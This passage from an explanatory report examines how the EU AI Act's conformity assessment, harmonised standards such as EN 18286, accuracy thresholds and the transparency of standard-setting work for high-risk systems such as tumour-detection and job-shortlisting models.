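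The word "probabilistic" can be read in different ways. Suppose the supplier of the tumour model sets a threshold of 75% sensitivity, and the model finds 80 of 100 tumours. The model passes if the threshold applies to the measured 80%, but fails if it applies to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which is about 71%. If the model found 800 of 1,000 tumours, the lower end would be about 77% and the model would pass on either reading.

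Article 8 gives regulators some basis for challenging a low threshold, because it requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. If most competing models found 90% of tumours, a regulator could argue that a threshold of 80% was not appropriate. The provider could reply that its rivals had tested on easier scans, and without a common test method the regulator would struggle to prove otherwise.

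### How a standard gains legal effect

EU product law has worked in much the same way since 1985. Legislators write "essential requirements" in general terms and leave the technical detail to standards. In a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, the European Commission described how this works for the AI Act:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request. It did so for AI in 2023 and issued an amended version in 2025.
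2. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend as observers but do not vote or write text.
3. The drafts go out for public enquiry, when anyone with an interest can comment.
4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard fulfils the request and offers the protection the law requires.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. This is called citation.

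Once a standard has been cited, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. Because of this presumption of conformity, an authority that doubts the provider has to show what is wrong. A provider who uses another method has to explain why it is good enough. Under Article 82, an authority can still demand corrective action if a system complies with the Act but endangers people.

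The presumption of conformity covers only what is in the standard. If a standard on accuracy required at least 85% sensitivity for a given use, following it would settle whether that level of sensitivity was appropriate. If it only required the provider to choose a sensitivity threshold and record the reasons, a provider could gain the presumption with a threshold of 60%.

### Which system takes which procedure

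*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the procedures and the dates in July 2026. It delayed the dates mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. Most high-risk rules had been due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later.

| System | Example | Procedure | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
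| Annex III, points 2 to 8 | Model that shortlists job applicants | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, point 1: biometrics | Face recognition against a watchlist | Internal control only if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I, Section A | Tumour model sold as a medical device | The procedure in the product law, extended to the AI requirements | 2 August 2028 |
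| Machinery, now in Annex I, Section B | Warehouse vehicle with a learned safety function | The procedure in the Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements still to be added | By 2 August 2028 |

Face unlock on a phone does not appear in the table because Annex III excludes systems that only confirm that somebody is who they claim to be.

Under **internal control**, the provider assesses itself. The supplier of a shortlisting model first checks that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation, including the metrics, test logs and signed test reports, to judge whether the model meets the Act's requirements. It also confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the model after release match the documentation. Finally, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the model in an EU database. No outsider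 has to see the test results before the model goes on sale, although authorities can ask for the documentation for ten years afterwards.

A **notified body** is an independent assessor designated by a national authority. It audits the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation, and where relevant it gets access to the training, validation and test data. It can ask for more evidence or more tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can demand access to the trained model and its parameters only if every other reasonable way of checking has failed. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and returns for periodic audits. The market surveillance authority takes on this role for systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

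This procedure is much stronger than internal control because the notified body can run tests, but the body still has to decide whether the result it measures is appropriate.

For products, the amended Article 43(3) adds the AI requirements to the assessment that the product law already prescribes. The notified body that examines the tumour model as a medical device will also examine it under the AI Act, with the same powers to see data and run tests. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws can start these assessments before they have a separate AI designation if an authority has checked points such as their independence. They must apply for the designation by 28 January 2028. A product that also falls under Annex III follows only the product procedure.

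Some product laws, including toy law, let manufacturers skip assessment by a notified body if they have applied harmonised standards. Manufacturers whose products contain high-risk AI keep this option only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the AI system. A toymaker whose AI system counts as high-risk cannot use the option until such standards or specifications exist.

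Some products may also face fewer requirements under the AI Act. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, so that parts of the Act need not apply. Manufacturers of medical devices therefore do not yet know exactly which of the Act's testing rules they will have to follow.

Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. If the supplier lawfully sells the first copy of its shortlisting model in November 2027, it can keep selling that model unchanged. This gives suppliers a reason not to retrain an old model, even when drift has made retraining advisable. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not require another assessment after the first. This rule resembles the American change plans for medical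 devices.

### Where the standards stand

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. EN 18286 is the first standard written to support the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it contains requirements and guidance for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector.

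The rest of the series was still in preparation when the Commission cited EN 18286:

| Subject | Document | Article it supports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | 17 | Cited |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Draft |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | 10 | Draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | Draft |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | 15 | Separate project since August 2026 |
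| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | 15 | Separate project since August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Draft |

Work on the standards is late. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the existing drafts. The European Commission reports that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The European Trade Union Confederation recounts in CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* that the Commission pressed JTC 21 in November 2025 to deliver the "long-overdue standards".

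CEN and CENELEC had already decided in October 2025 to speed up the development of standards. A small group now finishes the drafts, and if the public enquiry on a draft is positive, the final vote is skipped. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary. When there is no final vote, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If a patients' group found a serious gap in the accuracy draft, the standard might therefore be cited before the gap was closed.

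CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of EN 18286, dates from October 2025, a year before the standard's citation. At the same pace, a standard on accuracy would have to reach the draft stage by about the end of 2026 to be of use when the rules for Annex III begin to apply. Even then, suppliers would have no time to adapt their tests to it.

Article 41 allows the European Commission to issue its own technical rules, called "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning to do so, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It was instead considering filling the gaps with guidance, which would help suppliers interpret the law but would not give them a presumption of conformity.

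### What a provider can presume today

If the supplier of the shortlisting model follows EN 18286 in full, it can presume that its quality management system meets the parts of Article 17 that the citation covers. The citation reportedly covers Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The Implementing Decision determines the exact coverage, so the supplier should check the Decision rather than rely on the standard's title.

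Official documents describe the scope of this presumption differently. In its standardisation request, the European Commission described it as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. The Digital Omnibus, however, refers to a presumption for the obligations in Section 3 of the same chapter, which includes Article 17.

The supplier cannot presume that its model is accurate, robust or free of unwanted bias. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC expects EN 18286 to bring stronger safeguards against "unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". ANEC may be right, but, as with ISO/IEC 42001, a well-run company can still release a poor model.

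For everything else, the supplier has to show conformity itself in the technical documentation. It could measure performance with TS 4213, test for bias with TS 12791 and justify its thresholds in one of the ways described earlier. Following these documents is good evidence of careful work, but it creates no presumption of conformity because the Commission has not cited them. Following a draft creates no presumption either, so a brochure that promises "compliance with prEN 18229-4" has no legal effect.

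An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is no substitute for EN 18286. The European Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because the standard's concept of risk and overall aim differ from the Act's.

Two provisions give the supplier some help when there is no harmonised standard. Under Article 42(1), a system is presumed to meet the requirement on suitable data in Article 10(4) if the provider trained and tested it on data from the setting where people will use it. A shortlisting model for Portuguese hospitals would qualify if its data came from such hospitals, but not if it came from American software companies. Under a rule the EU added in 2026, a system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the declaration under that Act covers it. This doesn't help the supplier of the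 tumour model, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to medical devices.

The Digital Omnibus also makes testing for bias easier. Privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. The new Article 4a lets providers use such data to find and correct bias where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. Providers must limit access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.

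The missing standards matter most for biometrics. A company that sells face recognition for watchlists could assess its own system if it had applied harmonised standards covering the requirements. As long as there are none for accuracy or robustness, it has to go to a notified body. The supplier of the shortlisting model can assess its own system either way, and has more freedom in doing so while the standards are missing.

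### Who should fix the pass mark

JTC 21 could write a number into the standard on accuracy, prescribe a method for deriving one, or leave the choice to each provider.

Josep Soler Garrido and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, argued for prescriptive standards in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024). They wanted requirements that were clear enough to check and that covered the AI system itself, not just the organisation behind it. They also wanted the standards to address risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas ISO/IEC's AI standards tend to treat risk in terms of an organisation's objectives.

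The European Commission's checklist for reviewing standards reflects similar aims. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, contain reproducible tests, and set requirements for the product and not for the company's competence or resources. A clause such as "the provider shall define an acceptance criterion" would fit badly with the first rule. EN 18286 fits badly with the last, but Article 17 is itself about how a company works. The practical argument for prescriptive standards is that without a common limit, a notified body in Finland could reject a model that one in Portugal had certified.

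The argument against a common threshold is that no single number suits every use. ISO/IEC gave this reason for leaving thresholds out of its quality guidance, TS 25058, and the variety of uses in Annex III supports it. The same accuracy standard may have to cover exam scoring, credit checks and the sorting of emergency calls. A common minimum for accuracy could also be useless where positive cases are rare, because a program that always answered "no" would meet it.

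A limit also needs common test data. NIST can compare face-recognition products because they all process the same secret photographs. There is no such collection for shortlisting job applicants, so a supplier that tested on easy cases could meet a limit of "at least 85%" more easily than one that tested on hard cases.

These are good arguments against a single numerical limit for all uses of AI, but they are weaker against a separate limit for each use. Biometric schemes and functional safety both have limits for particular uses or levels of risk. The Digital Omnibus provides an opportunity to set similar limits for AI, because the Commission must now request documents that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and a product law together. A standard for AI in one kind of medical device could be narrow enough to include a limit.

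A standard can also be strict without setting a numerical threshold. It could require the provider to show that the lower end of the confidence interval reaches the provider's own threshold, compare the system with a trivial baseline and existing practice, and report results separately for each affected group. A provider that chose a threshold of 60% would then have to explain in writing why a system worse than the current procedure was appropriate.

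Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt raise a different objection in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). They argue that applying ideas such as fairness means answering hard moral questions, which standards committees lack the democratic legitimacy to do. The earlier examples contain several such questions, including whether a missed tumour is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and whether a shortlisting model should have equal error rates or equal precision across groups. Statistical expertise does not qualify anyone to make these decisions for the public. The European Ombudsman also observed, in opening an inquiry into the AI standards, that they involve broader discretionary choices as well as technical ones.

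Laux and colleagues expect committees to avoid the problem by writing down only what everybody already agrees on. That would leave the hard questions to AI developers while giving the public a false sense of safety. Laux and colleagues instead propose "ethical disclosure by default", in which standards would prescribe a minimum of testing, documentation and public reporting, and people closer to each use would decide what was acceptable. For the shortlisting model, the supplier would publish its error rates for each group by several fairness measures, and employers, works councils and regulators would judge them.

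The European Commission points out that it issues the request for standards, follows the committees' drafting and reviews the result, and that the European Parliament and member states can object to a cited standard. This oversight is a stronger check on standards that contradict the law than on value judgements, because the law requires only an "appropriate" level. The Commission also says that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal objectives, and a threshold could easily count as technical content.

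Another reply is that somebody has to decide, and a committee that includes consumer groups and trade unions is better than a supplier acting alone. This is somewhat persuasive as an argument against keeping committees out of such questions, but less so against disclosure by default, which also limits what suppliers can decide alone.

Disclosure also has a weakness. In New York City, few employers seem to have published bias audits of their hiring tools, and many of the audits used incomplete data. A standard could prevent some of this by specifying which data count, who has to be included and what the report must contain. A technical committee can write such rules without deciding what is fair. Bodies that answer to voters, such as legislators or sector regulators, would be better suited to set the levels themselves, but suppliers will set them if those bodies decline to act.

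### Access to the standards and to the drafting

The people affected by these levels have an interest in being able to read them, whoever sets them. Standards bodies hold copyright in their standards and fund part of their work by selling them. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers EN 18286 for download after purchase.

The EU's Court of Justice has limited this practice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Public.Resource.Org and the Irish group Right to Know then asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, and a lower court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions, finding an "overriding public interest" in disclosing the standards despite the copyright (Euronews, 2024).

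The European Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but says that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Commission has cited it. On that view, a rejected job applicant can now ask the Commission for EN 18286, but cannot use the judgment to obtain the drafts on bias and accuracy. The Commission applies the same reasoning to minutes, agendas and experts' contributions, and adds that releasing this material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

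The public can therefore see the result but not the reasons for it. If a future standard on bias allowed a gap of ten percentage points between groups, the applicant could read the figure but not find out who had proposed it or what the alternatives were. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, the committee's code of conduct also stops them from revealing the names or employers of others who took part. Some confidentiality can be defended, since experts may speak more frankly and compromise more easily in private, but this is a better reason to keep individual remarks secret than to withhold a list of members and their employers.

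Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that large technology companies dominated JTC 21 and that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients and make working documents public. In answers to earlier questions from the group, the European Commission (2025) said it wanted the standards to cover all elements of the Act's requirements and had been clarifying how far international standards could do this.

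The Commission disputed the charge of domination. It cited a survey by JTC 21's inclusiveness group in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The figure is hard to interpret because "independents" could include consultants who work for technology companies, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics and could not see the experts' employers on the committee's platform. A count of experts also shows little about influence, because a company can pay several people to attend every meeting. The EU does fund organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, giving them about 4.2 million euros a year in total for work on standards of all kinds. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality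 management.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission further on secrecy in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that the judges had ruled only on finished standards. They had not decided whether there could also be an overriding public interest in disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about which legal instruments the Commission could use to require more openness from the standards bodies.

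In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. She concluded that it had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She nevertheless stressed the importance of transparency in designing measures that play a key role in carrying out EU law. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she publicly called on the Commission to make the process more open. The Ombudsman can only recommend changes, so the Commission will decide whether to make the drafting of the standards on accuracy, robustness and bias easier to follow.
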